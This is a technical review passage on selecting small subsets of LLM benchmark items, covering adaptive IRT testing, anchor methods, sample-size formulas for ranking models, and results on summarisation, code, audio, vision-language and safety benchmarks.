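TailoredBench ranked models better than random sampling, Anchor Points and gp-IRT on all five benchmarks. With 20 items, its average tau was 0.710, against 0.659 for the best of the other three on each benchmark. Ignoring ties, this means it put 85% of model pairs in the right order, up from 83%. The score error fell by 31% on average across set sizes.

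Some of that gain comes from other changes to the method. With 30 items, tau fell from 0.740 to 0.724 without the adjustment for difficulty, and to 0.720 when correlation replaced a simpler distance, the sum of absolute differences between scores. The choice of sources also mattered. On GSM8K, tau dropped sharply when *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* used less and less similar sources while keeping their number fixed. Adding more sources helped at first, then hurt as dissimilar models joined the pool. The sources selected for a target tended to come from its own family.

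However, the sources and targets came from random splits, so this doesn't test stronger models. If every source is weaker than the target, even the most similar ones may have failed the items that matter most. The filtering also needs a large pool of sources. *Learning More from Less* found that TailoredBench did poorly with few sources because it discarded some of the little information available.

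### Choosing each item from the answers so far

Adaptive testing can change the next item after every answer, as many computerised exams for people do. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* does this with a two-parameter IRT model fitted to 102 language models. Every target gets the same first item. After each answer, the method updates its estimate of the target's ability, then picks the unused item with the most Fisher information at that ability. The next item is usually harder after a right answer and easier after a wrong one.

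Choosing items adaptively addresses part of the ceiling problem, because a strong model quickly moves past items it would almost certainly solve. Experiments on six models, with 61 to 94 training checkpoints each, separated the effect of adaptive selection from the effect of reporting an ability estimate instead of the share of correct answers.

| Measure | Items | Random items, share right | Random items, ability | Adaptive items, ability |
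|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank distance (lower is better) | 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| | 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| Agreement with training order (higher is better) | 10 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| | 50 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.86 |

Rank distance measures how far a model's rank on one benchmark is from its rank on another that tests the same ability. Agreement with training order is the Spearman correlation between a checkpoint's position in training and its estimated performance, assuming that more training should improve results. The ability estimate accounted for more than half of the improvement in rank distance. Adaptive selection mattered much more for ordering checkpoints. Anchor Points did almost exactly as well as random items scored by the share right, with rank distances of 20.0 and 15.2 and agreement of 0.48 and 0.62.

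Choosing items adaptively can delay a benchmark's ceiling. In a training run of the open model OLMo2-7B, accuracy on 500 random HellaSwag items levelled off during the last 30% of training, while estimated ability on 500 adaptively chosen items kept rising. Adaptive selection also nearly always avoided mislabelled questions. On MMLU, a set of 100 adaptively chosen items contained an average of 0.01 known labelling errors, compared with 0.75 in a random set.

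The number of items can also vary from model to model. One test on HellaSwag stopped once the standard error of the ability estimate was smaller than the average gap between neighbouring models on the leaderboard. An early checkpoint of OLMo1-7B needed about 20 items to reach this precision, and one midway through training needed more than 80.

But adaptive testing still depends on which items the source models could solve. An IRT model gives roughly the same maximum difficulty to every item that no source solved. A target stronger than all the sources soon reaches those items, and the difficulty estimates don't show which of them are harder. The experiments on checkpoints don't show how well adaptive testing would rank such targets.

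*Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır and colleagues, January 2026) extended adaptive testing to graded scores, such as ratings of a summary. According to Bowyer and colleagues, in its statistical model an item's expected score μ rises with the target's ability, and actual scores vary around μ with a variance proportional to μ(1 − μ). Scores therefore vary most when μ is 0.5 and very little when it is close to 0 or 1.

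#### An adaptive method tested on stronger models

In *BayesAME*, Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues (2026) dispute the conclusion that selection brings little benefit. To test their own adaptive method on stronger models, they used the 10 best models on each benchmark as targets, left out the next 20%, and drew the source models from the rest.

BayesAME groups items on which the source models had identical results. It first assumes that the target model will do about as well on each group as the sources did, and that groups with similar source results will have similar target results. Each answer from the target updates the estimates for all related groups. The method then picks the item that should most reduce the uncertainty about the full score, and stops when the estimate is stable and its uncertainty is below the user's limit. If too many items share the same source results, the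 groups are too coarse to guide this choice, so the method picks items at random.

On MMLU-Pro, BayesAME with confidences reduced the error for stronger targets by 34% compared with a plain random mean. A version that chose its items at random reduced the error by 24%, so most of the gain came from the prediction formula. With right-or-wrong scores, BayesAME had to choose items at random, and it reduced the error by 17%, about the same as a version of AIPW. A version of ridge regression on random items failed again, with more than ten times the error of the plain mean.

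These percentages come from a measure that covers every possible set size and gives more weight to errors on large sets, so they are weak evidence about sets of 10 to 30 items. Cordero Encinar and colleagues also report that BayesAME preserves rankings well, but their main evidence is about scores.

The same experiments include a version of weighted anchors that adds items one at a time. With confidences, it did worse than random sampling for stronger targets on four of five multiple-choice benchmarks, but better on ARC-Challenge. With right-or-wrong scores, its errors were many times larger. Confidences therefore seem to make weighted anchors much less fragile, though this version still had no general advantage over random sampling.

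### Adding newer source models

The simplest remedy is to run some of the new, stronger models on every item, add their results to the response matrix and choose the anchors again. Maia Polo and colleagues recommend periodically updating both the items and the IRT parameters, and *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* gives similar advice. Once a few strong models have solved some of the previously unsolved items, the columns for those items are no longer all identical, so the selection method can begin to distinguish them.

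Choosing new anchors with stronger source models takes extra runs. Suppose a team has ranked 40 models on 30 anchors, then runs five stronger models on all 1,000 items to choose a new set of 30. Those runs take 5,000 answers. Keeping the 40 older models in the ranking takes up to 1,200 more, if they have to be run on the new anchors. With an IRT model, the team can keep the old answers and recalculate the abilities, because models don't all need to answer the same items.

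Five new models may also be too few to show which hard items behave alike. If the best models solve almost every item in the benchmark, no new choice of anchors will separate them.

### One set for every model or a set for each

With a fixed set, all target models answer the same items. A team can run the items in large batches, compare any two models answer by answer, and rank the models by a simple count. Much of the sampling error also cancels out in these comparisons. Bowyer and colleagues studied fixed sets partly because such sets are simple, easy to interpret and quick to run.

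Choosing a separate set of items for each model can waste fewer items, but the raw scores then aren't comparable between models. An adaptive test keeps choosing items that the target has roughly an even chance of solving, so strong and weak models may both get about half of their items right. The ranking then depends mostly on the fitted model's estimates of item difficulty. Suppose two targets each solve 10 of 20 equally discriminating items, with estimated average difficulties of 1.0 for the first and 1.2 for the second. The second ranks higher. But if the estimates, which come from the source models' answers, are 0.3 too high for the second target's items, the order is wrong, and the targets' own answers would not reveal the mistake.

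Adaptive tests are also harder to run in parallel, because the next item depends on the previous answer. A team can still test many models at once, but it can't send all of one model's items together. The calculations can also add a delay. An early adaptive version of the method in *tinyBenchmarks* reduced score errors on MMLU but took more than five minutes to run.

Some methods combine the two approaches. TailoredBench gives every target the same 10 items, then chooses the rest separately for each target. When BayesAME evaluates several targets together, it first runs all of them on the same random 10% of the benchmark to learn how their results are related. Evaluating targets together took fewer items than evaluating them separately to reach the same accuracy when their results were highly correlated, but did slightly worse when they had little in common.

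A fixed random sample is the safer choice for ranking new models that may be stronger than every source model. It kept its accuracy in the one detailed test of rankings above the source models' range, and its score doesn't depend on a statistical model fitted to weaker systems. Adaptive testing is more attractive for following a training run, where ability changes a lot from one checkpoint to the next and existing models already cover most of the range.

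## How ranking accuracy falls as the evaluation set shrinks

The number of items needed depends mostly on how close the models' scores are. Thirty random items will usually separate a strong model from a weak one, but separating two models that score one point apart may take thousands. For random samples, a short formula gives the chance of ranking a pair of models correctly. There is no such formula for clustered anchors, so researchers measure that chance on models whose full results they already have.

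### The formula for random samples

Suppose model A beats model B by D on the full benchmark, and exactly one of them is right on a share d of the items. Give each item a value of +1 if only A gets it right, −1 if only B does, and 0 if their results match. These values average D over the benchmark. Their variance is d − D², because the squared value is 1 on a share d of the items and 0 on the rest. The average over n random items is roughly normal, with a standard deviation of √((d − D²)/n), and A ranks first when that average is above zero:

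P(correct order) ≈ Φ(D√n / √(d − D²))

Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. It reaches 80% at z = 0.84, so an 80% chance requires about 0.71 × (d − D²)/D² items. The table uses d = 0.30.

| Gap | 10 items | 30 items | 100 items | 300 items | 1,000 items | Items for 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 72% | 85% | 97% | over 99% | over 99% | 21 |
| 5 points | 61% | 69% | 82% | 94% | over 99% | 84 |
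| 2 points | 55% | 58% | 64% | 74% | 88% | 530 |
| 1 point | 52% | 54% | 57% | 62% | 72% | 2,120 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of items. With a 2-point gap, a 10-item sample is barely better than a coin toss.

The formula assumes that both models answer the same randomly drawn items, that every answer is right or wrong, and that the sample is a small part of the benchmark. It also treats each model's answer to an item as fixed. If answers change from run to run, the models will disagree more often, which raises d and the number of items needed.

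The normal approximation is rough for very small samples, mainly because of ties. With a 5-point gap and 10 items, an exact calculation gives a 50% chance that A scores higher, a 28% chance that B does, and a 22% chance that they tie. The 61% in the table includes about half of those ties as correct rankings.

The value of d varies widely between pairs. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared adjacently ranked models in the top ten of a public MMLU-Pro leaderboard, using all 12,032 items. The last column below gives Kotawala's estimate of how many items are needed for a reliable significance test, and the values of d and the 80% column follow from that estimate.

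| Ranks compared | Gap (points) | d | Items for 80% correct order | Items for a significance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.18 | 3% | 150 | 1,700 |
| 4 and 5 | 6.61 | 24% | 39 | 430 |
| 5 and 6 | 1.88 | 26% | 520 | 5,800 |
| 8 and 9 | 0.86 | 12% | 1,180 | 13,100 |

Separating the models ranked 1 and 2 takes less than a third as many items as separating those ranked 5 and 6, even though the top two are closer in accuracy, because the top two disagree so rarely. They may be versions of the same underlying model. But because d is so low, they would differ on only four or five of 150 items, and would tie about 14% of the time.

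### Proving that one model is better

Even if a sample size gives the right order 80% of the time, a particular result may still be wrong. A significance test is stricter. At the usual 5% level, with an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, the factor 0.71 in the formula becomes 7.85, so the test needs about eleven times as many items. With d = 0.30, a 5-point gap requires 930 items instead of 84, and a 2-point gap requires 5,900 instead of 530.

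By this standard, even all of MMLU-Pro was too small for four of Kotawala's nine neighbouring pairs. If we treat the benchmark's items as a sample of the questions someone could have asked, the full benchmark's order for these four pairs is itself uncertain, so a small set that reverses it may lose little real information.

When Kotawala allowed for items in the same subject behaving alike, the number of items needed to separate the models ranked 4 and 5 rose from 432 to 13,621, because a few subjects produced most of the gap between them. This increase matters to a team that keeps only a few subjects or wants its ranking to hold for new ones, but it doesn't affect how well a random sample reproduces the benchmark's own order.

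Comparing many models produces more differences that appear significant only by chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compares six similar models on the same 1,497 MMLU-Pro items, where their accuracies ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly when tested one at a time, but only three did after a correction for multiple comparisons.

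Small benchmarks can fail to separate even the top systems. *PolyRoute* (2026) introduces a multilingual benchmark with 322 items in its main comparison, and the top five fine-tuned systems disagree on an average of 3.6% of them. At the 1% significance level, the smallest detectable gap between these systems is 3.6 points, which is larger than any gap between them. Each language has only about 26 items. With that few, the gap between two systems that disagree on 25% of items would have to be 34 points to be detectable, so the benchmark doesn't rank systems by language.

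*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) suggests at least 1,000 questions for a new benchmark. Running models on the same questions reduces the number needed. Across 40 model pairs from an older leaderboard, Kotawala's formula for shared items required a median of 2.15 times fewer items than a formula that treats the two models' samples as independent.

### Agreement and MDAD

For methods other than random sampling, Yauney and colleagues directly measure the chance of ranking two models correctly. They sort every pair of target models into bins by the gap between their scores on the full benchmark. Each bin is half a point wide, except the first. Agreement is the share of pairs in a bin for which the model with the higher full-benchmark score also scores higher on the small set.

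The MDAD is then the smallest gap at which agreement reaches 80%. If a set orders 66% of pairs correctly at a 2-point gap, 75% at 3 points and 81% at 4 points, with no gaps measured in between, its MDAD is 4 points. The set orders closer pairs correctly less than 80% of the time, though any given pair may still be in the right order.

Yauney and colleagues tested four selection methods and two kinds of random sampling on MMLU, MMLU-Pro, BIG-Bench Hard and GPQA. They used results from 366 models for MMLU and from a pool of 470 for the other benchmarks. They selected between 10 and 1,000 items, with a maximum of 200 for GPQA. In each of 50 trials, they split every benchmark in half, chose the items from one half, and drew new models, usually 300 source models and 50 target models.

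The table gives MDADs in points. "IRT clustering" is the version of *tinyBenchmarks* tested in the paper. A dash marks a value the paper shows only in a graph.

| Benchmark | Items | Anchor Points | IRT clustering | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 10 | 3 | 12.5 | 20 |
| MMLU | 250 | 2 or less | 2 or less | 2 or less |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 3.5 | – | – |
| MMLU-Pro | 50 | 4.1 | 5.2 | 6.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 100 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 4.4 |
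| MMLU-Pro | 250 | 2 or less | 2 or less | 2 or less |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 10 | 6 | 16 | almost 15 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 100 | – | 4 | – |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 250 | 2 or less | 2 or less | 2 or less |
| GPQA | 10 | 6 to 6.5 | – | – |
| GPQA | 200 | 2 or less | 2 or less | 2 or less |

(The MMLU-Pro figures for 50 and 100 items come from a separate check with 100 trials, with margins of about 1 point, so they may not be strictly comparable with the rest. The paper's abstract gives 4 points for BIG-Bench Hard with 10 items, while its results section gives 6.)

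On MMLU, 10 items chosen by Anchor Points could separate models 3 points apart, whereas 10 random items could only separate models at least 20 points apart. But no method with 10 items could reliably order models closer than 3 points on MMLU, 3.5 on MMLU-Pro, 6 on BIG-Bench Hard or about 6.5 on GPQA. For two models 2 points apart on MMLU-Pro, no 10-item set gave the right order more than 65% of the time.

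Ties may account for some of that advantage. Yauney and colleagues' definition of agreement requires the better model to score strictly higher, so a tie counts as a failure. Models often tie when scored on ten right-or-wrong answers, but hardly ever when scored by a weighted average of confidences.

Random sampling caught up at around 250 items on the three larger benchmarks and 200 on GPQA. With 500 MMLU-Pro items, many methods, including random sampling, correctly ordered pairs of models 2 points apart more than 90% of the time.

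The formula fits the results for randomly chosen items when the evaluation set is small. An MDAD of 6.6 points with 50 items implies a d of 0.31, and 4.4 points with 100 items implies 0.28. With 500 items and a 2-point gap, a d of 0.30 would predict 79%, well below the actual result. Close neighbours on a public leaderboard are often variants of one another, so their d is probably lower.

Yauney and colleagues also judged the rankings against the half of each benchmark not used to select items, and MDADs hardly changed on the three larger benchmarks. Choosing items separately within each MMLU-Pro subject made the sets less reliable on these new questions, raising the average MDAD by 0.4 points for Anchor Points and by 1.1 to 1.2 points for the other methods.

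### Why clustered anchors stall

On MMLU-Pro, Anchor Points had an MDAD of 3.5 points with 10 items and 3.7 with 100. The margins of error allow for some improvement, but using ten times as many anchors clearly helped very little. At 1,000 items, Anchor Points had the highest MDAD of all the methods.

Yauney and colleagues suspect that the cause is the uneven cluster weights described earlier, which gave a tenth of the 1,000 anchors half of the total weight. Dividing 1 by the sum of the squared weights is a common way to estimate how many equally weighted answers a weighted average is equivalent to. With those cluster sizes, the 1,000 anchors are equivalent to at most about 340 such answers. The IRT clusters were much more even. On MMLU, 5% of them held a single item, and the largest tenth held 21% of the items.

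There is also a ceiling on how accurately the weighted score can rank models, because average confidence doesn't rank them exactly as accuracy does. A random sample scored by correct answers has no such ceiling. In the GLUE results of Vivek and colleagues, random sampling caught up with the weighted score before 100 items in 19 of the 30 combinations of task and model group, and later overtook it in five of those. Returns diminished sooner on simple datasets such as SST-2 than on more complex ones such as MNLI.

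In *Random Is Almost Enough?*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found a similar plateau in score errors on much larger evaluation sets. They averaged the errors, in points, over 44 text benchmarks.

| Share of items kept | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor Points | 7.7 | 7.2 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 4.7 |
| Random | 7.4 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 1.1 |

Sampling theory predicts the random row almost exactly. The error of an estimate from n items drawn at random from N is proportional to √((N − n)/(n(N − 1))), which falls by a factor of seven as n grows from 2% to 50% of N. The error of Anchor Points fell by less than half over the same range.

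Ling and colleagues used only five source models, half the minimum that Vivek and colleagues recommend, so clustering had little data. Models may also share much of the error, which would then have little effect on rankings. On ten benchmarks for AI agents, Anchor Points had a small advantage at 2% (12.4 points against 13.3) but none at 5%.

For larger sets, Ling and colleagues propose BestRand, which tries to avoid an unlucky random draw.

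1. Draw a random pool four times as large as the set you want.
2. Run five "probe" models on the pool.
3. Draw 128 candidate sets from the pool.
4. Keep the set on which the five probe models' average scores are closest to their averages over the whole pool.

BestRand reduced the error on the text benchmarks from 7.4 to 6.3 points with 2% of the items and from 2.1 to 1.7 with 20%. Its theory mainly concerns samples that are too easy or too hard for every model at once. This error cancels out when models are compared on the same items, so BestRand may improve score estimates more than rankings.

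### How one tau hides close pairs

Under this formula, Kendall's tau depends heavily on how far apart the models are. With 100 random items, d = 0.30 and five models spaced 5 points apart, about 92% of pairs should be in the right order, for a tau of 0.84. If the models are 1 point apart, only 64% of pairs should be in the right order, and tau falls to 0.28.

Yauney and colleagues saw this with real models. Rankings from ten anchors had a tau of 0.73 on BIG-Bench Hard and 0.43 on GPQA, although the MDAD was about 6 points on both. Model accuracies ranged from 25% to 75% on BIG-Bench Hard but only from 21% to 45% on GPQA, so far fewer pairs of models were more than 6 points apart on GPQA.

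A ranking can also have a high tau and still swap many models in the middle, where each model has close competitors on both sides. The best model is usually well ahead of most others. Yauney and colleagues examined 32 instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter models, most of which scored between 27% and 40% on MMLU-Pro. With 25 items, every method had an MDAD of at least 5 points. The top model differed by more than 5 points from two thirds of the other models, but a middle model differed by that much from only a third.

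Of the pairs among these 32 models, 51% were no more than 5 points apart, so a 10- or 25-item set couldn't order those pairs reliably. With 1,000 items, most methods had an MDAD of 2 points, which still left 21% of the pairs unresolved. Comparing models of different sizes is much easier. When Yauney and colleagues compared models of about 7 billion parameters with models of about 70 billion, only 6.9% of pairs were less than 5 points apart.

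*Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) reports a similar contrast for a benchmark of 899 items. Random halves kept the same model in first place 94% of the time, and tau between the half and full rankings of the top ten averaged 0.89. But score gaps below about 2 points were too small to resolve, so the paper warns against reading much into ranks in the crowded middle. The tau values are also somewhat inflated, because the full benchmark includes the half it is compared with.

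Raising an already high tau takes many more items. If small gaps between models' scores are about equally common at every size, the share of wrongly ordered pairs is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so halving that share takes four times as many items. The random samples in *Putting HUMANS first* fit this rule, needing about 127 items to reach a tau of 0.8 (10% of pairs in the wrong order) and about 500 to reach 0.9 (5%).

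### Spending more items on the best models

A team that mostly cares about the top of the ranking can run different models on different numbers of items. *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* (Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues, 2023) developed this idea for HELM, a suite with 16 core scenarios and about 65,000 items. Running one model on the full suite could cost more than $10,000.

Perlitz and colleagues first studied how often 37 models changed places in the ranking. Neighbours often swapped even with the full sample. Models two places apart swapped less than 5% of the time, on average, with a quarter of the computation. For models much further apart, a hundredth of the computation was enough to keep swaps rare.

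Flash-HELM ranks strong models more precisely than weak ones and gives the best model the most precise test available. The allowed error in rank is four places from rank 20 down, three for ranks 10 to 19, two for ranks 5 to 9, and one near the top.

1. Run the new model on a random sample of 20 items per scenario.
2. Find its rank among the existing models.
3. Subtract the likely error in rank at this sample size, to get the best rank it could plausibly deserve.
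4. Stop if the sample is precise enough for that rank. Otherwise, repeat with 50, 200 and 1,000 items, and finally with everything.

Suppose the first sample gives each model's rank to within four places. A model ranked 31st could be 27th at best, so its testing stops. A model ranked 12th could be as high as 8th, so it moves on to a larger sample.

Perlitz and colleagues tried this on seven models left out of their analysis. The ranks stayed close to the full HELM ranks and within the intended margins, with up to 200 times less computation. The 200-fold reduction matches an evaluation that stops after the first sample, which uses 20 items from each of 16 scenarios, or 320 out of 65,000.

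Flash-HELM needs no anchors, but it does need full results for existing models so that a new model can be compared with them on any sample. Two new models that stop at different sample sizes share only some of their items. If their ranks are close, a team should run both on the larger sample before choosing between them.

### When the true ranking isn't independent

A high tau means little if the small set's ranking and the "true" ranking rest on the same assumptions. For example, *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) took its true ranking of 12 models from abilities that an IRT model had estimated from all 29,309 items. To score a small set, it kept the IRT model's item parameters fixed and estimated the abilities again from fewer answers.

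Random sets did very well on this test. The table shows Kendall's tau for two ways of scoring random items. Each cell has two figures because Mandujano Reyes averaged two groups of 20 random draws separately.

| Random items | Scored by ability | Scored by right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.86–0.87 | 0.78–0.79 |
| 200 | 0.96 | 0.86–0.88 |
| 1,000 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.89–0.90 |

A tau of 0.99 here mostly shows that the fitted model produces consistent rankings from the full and small sets. If its item parameters are wrong, both rankings will contain the same mistakes. Mandujano Reyes acknowledges this and doesn't treat the strong results from random sets as evidence against choosing items by information. The same study could confidently separate only 2 of the 66 pairs of models, so most of the order that the random sets reproduced was already uncertain.

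A fairer test ranks models by plain accuracy on the full benchmark, or uses an outside ranking. Even then, the full ranking may depend on arbitrary choices. HELM ranked models by how often each one beat the others in each scenario, and Perlitz and colleagues found that its top two models swapped places when a weaker model, Cohere Medium, was removed from the comparison.

In one check, which doesn't use the full ranking, *BenchBrowser* (2026) draws two independent random subsets of the same size, ranks the models on each, and computes tau between the two rankings. Both rankings contain sampling error, so this tau will usually be lower than one measured against the full benchmark. A low value means that another draw could have produced a different order.

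### Choosing a set size

The number of items should follow from the smallest gap that would change a decision. A team can work it out as follows.

1. **Set the gap D.** If a 1-point improvement wouldn't change which model the team uses, there is no reason to pay for detecting it.
2. **Estimate d.** Count the items on which exactly one of two similar models is right, using stored results or a pilot of about 100 shared items. Using the largest d among the pairs that matter is safer than using the average.
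3. **Choose how reliable the order must be.** The number of random items is k × (d − D²)/D², where k comes from the table below. The last column uses a gap of 3 points and d = 0.20.

| Goal | k | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct order 80% of the time | 0.71 | 157 |
| Correct order 90% of the time | 1.64 | 363 |
| Correct order 95% of the time | 2.71 | 599 |
| Significant at the 5% level, 80% of the time | 7.85 | 1,740 |

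4. **Adjust for the number of models.** Picking the winner from ten models involves nine comparisons. If the best model leads each of the others by 3 points, about 1,430 items are enough for it to come first at least 95% of the time.
5. **Adjust for a small benchmark.** To match the order on a benchmark of N items, a team can replace n with n × N/(N + n − 1). On a benchmark of 1,000 items, 599 becomes 375. This doesn't apply to the significance test, which concerns questions beyond the benchmark.
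6. **Decide whether anchors are worth using.** They are most useful if the budget is below about 100 items, confidences are available and the targets resemble the source models. On MMLU-Pro, 10 anchors may be enough for gaps of about 4 points, but adding a few dozen more is unlikely to resolve gaps of 2. For those, a larger random sample is the better choice.
7. **Test the size on models with full results.** Repeat the selection many times, leaving the test models out of it, and measure agreement at the chosen gap. The models should be about as close together as the ones the team wants to rank.

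*Music I Care About* (2026) measured the smallest detectable gap on a music benchmark, using ten random subsets at each size. The gap was 30 points with 15 items, 12 with 75, 6 with 300 and 2 with 1,500. Each test combined the results of all ten subsets, so the smallest detectable gap may be larger with a single subset.

After the run, the team should treat models closer than D as tied. If the choice between two of them still matters, the team can run only those two on more items from the same random ordering.

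## Anchor sets for open-ended answers, safety tests and whole benchmark suites

Most of the evidence for anchor selection comes from short questions with one right answer. Many current benchmarks grade a summary, run a program, check whether a model refuses a harmful request, or let it work on one task for many minutes. Anchor selection still applies because it needs only a score for each model on each item, but these scores can follow different patterns from those on short-answer questions.

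### Graded summaries

Bowyer and colleagues tested graded scores on two summarisation datasets, GovReport and BioLaySumm. Automatic measures scored each summary from 0 to 1, for example on how closely its wording matched a reference summary. The data covered 21 models, each at four temperatures (a setting that controls how random the output is). All versions of a model were placed in the same group, either sources or targets.

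With 32 versions as sources, mRMR sets tended to rank the targets better than clustered anchors did, but they did not consistently beat a random search. One likely reason is that mRMR has to estimate mutual information between graded scores, which is hard with only a few dozen models.

Kernel ridge regression also lost its advantage, and a version that didn't use pairs of items predicted better. Bowyer and colleagues suspect that a graded score already contains the fine detail that right-or-wrong items provide only in combination.

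### Several attempts at each problem

For their pass@k tests (success in at least one of k attempts), Bowyer and colleagues ran ten models at three temperatures on four Python benchmarks, with 128 attempts per problem. They selected the items using single-attempt results from 5, 10 or 15 source versions. They then fitted new regression weights for each k but kept the cluster weights the same.

The clustered anchors that did best at 10% and 15% of the items used a regression instead of cluster weights. They probably beat the mRMR sets because mRMR tends to select medium-difficulty items, which stop separating models as k grows. For example, if two models solve a medium item in 40% and 60% of attempts and a hard item in 1% and 3%, both will almost certainly solve the medium item at least once in ten attempts, but the hard item will still separate them.

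| Attempts (k) | Gap on the medium item | Gap on the hard item |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 points | 2 points |
| 4 | 10 points | 8 points |
| 16 | under 0.1 points | 24 points |
| 64 | under 0.1 points | 38 points |

Clustered sets keep some hard items, and at high k those items account for most of the separation between models. The evidence is thin, though, because with 15 source versions, the targets came from at most five different models.

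### Several metrics at once

Some benchmarks score each answer in several ways, and the scores can rank models differently. On Bench2Drive, a driving benchmark with four metrics, only one of the six pairs of metrics had rankings that correlated at 0.85 or higher. Anchors that represent one metric well may therefore represent another badly.

Lin and colleagues chose 20% of the items using one metric, then used those items to estimate scores on the other metrics. They tested this on 15 benchmark configurations with 85 metrics in total. Each of five selection methods, including Anchor Points, had a larger error than a random sample of the same size in 71% to 98% of these comparisons. This may be partly because they used only six source models, which is too few for clustering. But items that gave better estimates than a random sample on the metric used to choose them often gave worse estimates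 on the others.

Their method, HoloCosm, chooses one set for all the metrics.

1. For each source model and metric, measure the score error of a candidate set. Divide it by the spread of the source models' scores on that metric, so that metrics on different scales count equally, and average the results.
2. For each pair of source models, measure how much the set shrinks the true gap between them. If the true gap is 10 points and the set shows 4, the loss is 6. If the set reverses the order by 2 points, the loss is 12. A gap that is too wide costs nothing. Divide by the metric's median gap and average again.
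3. Draw 128 random sets and find the ranking loss that the best quarter of them stay within. This becomes the limit.
4. Start from the set with the smallest score error within the limit. Swap single items as long as this reduces the score error without breaking the limit.
5. Run the target models and correct their averages for how easy or hard the source models found the chosen items.

The last step applies the same correction to every target model, so it improves the scores without changing the ranking.

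Compared with random sampling, HoloCosm reduced the average error from 0.36 to 0.24 standard deviations and raised the average Spearman correlation from 0.884 to 0.915. The correlation rose from 0.59 to 0.80 on a driving benchmark with 82 items, but both methods reached 0.88 on a story benchmark with 1,179 items.

### Audio models

*Putting HUMANS first* covers 40 tasks with about 16,000 items. Running all 18 models on them took 1,520 GPU-hours and $2,400 in fees. Each task counts equally in the full score, regardless of its size, so the clustering gives more weight to items from small tasks. The table shows the average Pearson correlation between estimated and full scores for the six models not used to choose the items. This correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line.

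| Items | Random | Anchor Points | Combined features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.559 | 0.797 | 0.651 |
| 20 | 0.718 | 0.856 | 0.831 |
| 30 | 0.784 | 0.884 | 0.878 |
| 50 | 0.856 | 0.907 | 0.934 |
| 100 | 0.916 | 0.940 | 0.963 |
| 200 | 0.959 | 0.952 | 0.977 |

By 200 items, random sampling overtook Anchor Points. The combined method clusters items by the source models' scores, embeddings of the prompt's text and sound, and whether the task needs audio input or output. Using sound embeddings alone gave erratic results, with a correlation of 0.736 for 10 items and 0.445 for 20.

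The study also collected 776 ratings from people who had each talked to one of seven models for ten minutes. The correlation with these ratings levelled off at about 0.85 for both the selected subsets and the full benchmark, so running more items would not have raised it. A regression trained on the ratings reached 0.98, but seven models are very few for such a test.

### Vision-language suites

Shortening can also apply to many benchmarks at once. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (Ok, Kang and Lee, 2026) starts with 43 benchmarks for models that take both images and text. Its method, PRIMEBench, has four stages.

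| Stage | What it keeps | Items left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | All 43 benchmarks | 386,324 |
| Cleaning | Items that some model fails and that most models can't solve without the image | 270,408 |
| One benchmark per category | In each of 18 categories, the benchmark that best follows the category's average, with extra items where the match is weak | 222,376 |
| Item pruning | About 5% of the items | 11,498 |
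| Category pruning | The five categories whose average best reproduces the ranking from all 18 | 9,377 |

Item pruning groups each benchmark's items by embeddings of their text and images. From each group, it keeps the item with the highest sum of two numbers: how much the models' scores on it vary, and how much adding the image changes its embedding. Most of the improvement over selection by variance alone came from the grouping.

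The final suite's ranking of 30 models had a Spearman correlation of 0.959 with the ranking from all the cleaned benchmarks. However, the suite had been selected using results from the same 30 models. When it was selected using 15 models and tested on the other 15, the correlation averaged 0.892. Without item pruning, the average was 0.901, so most of the disagreement came from dropping benchmarks and categories.

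In a separate test of item pruning on unseen models, Anchor Points narrowly led when the methods kept 1% or 2% of the items (0.904 against 0.902 for PRIMEBench at 1%). PRIMEBench led from 5% upwards (0.925 against 0.920). Each category kept at least 100 items, or all of them if it had fewer, so even the smallest sets weren't tiny. The main comparison didn't include a random sample, so it doesn't show how much either method improves on random sampling.

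Pruning tends to remove items that every current model fails, because scores on them don't vary, but later models may differ on these items. Ok and colleagues therefore released a separate set of 1,653 items that are hard for every current model family. This set separates the oldest and newest Qwen models, but nobody yet knows whether it will separate future ones.

### Safety benchmarks

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* applies IRT to six safety benchmarks, treating a safe response as a correct answer. It compares adaptive testing with fixed sets chosen by Fisher information. It tests the total-information rule and the greedy rule described earlier, along with a version of the greedy rule that picks from four difficulty bands in turn so that the set includes both easy and hard items.

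The table gives Spearman correlations with the full ranking for ten held-out models, averaged over 70 to 100 splits. Except on SafetyBench, the number of items is the smallest tested size at which adaptive testing reached 0.90. "Fixed" is the greedy rule without bands.

| Benchmark | Items used | Adaptive | Fixed | Anchor Points | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 6 of 5,694 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
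| Anthropic Red Team | 51 of 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 17 of 400 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 20 of 100 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 78 of 1,273 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | over 3,000 of 11,435 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

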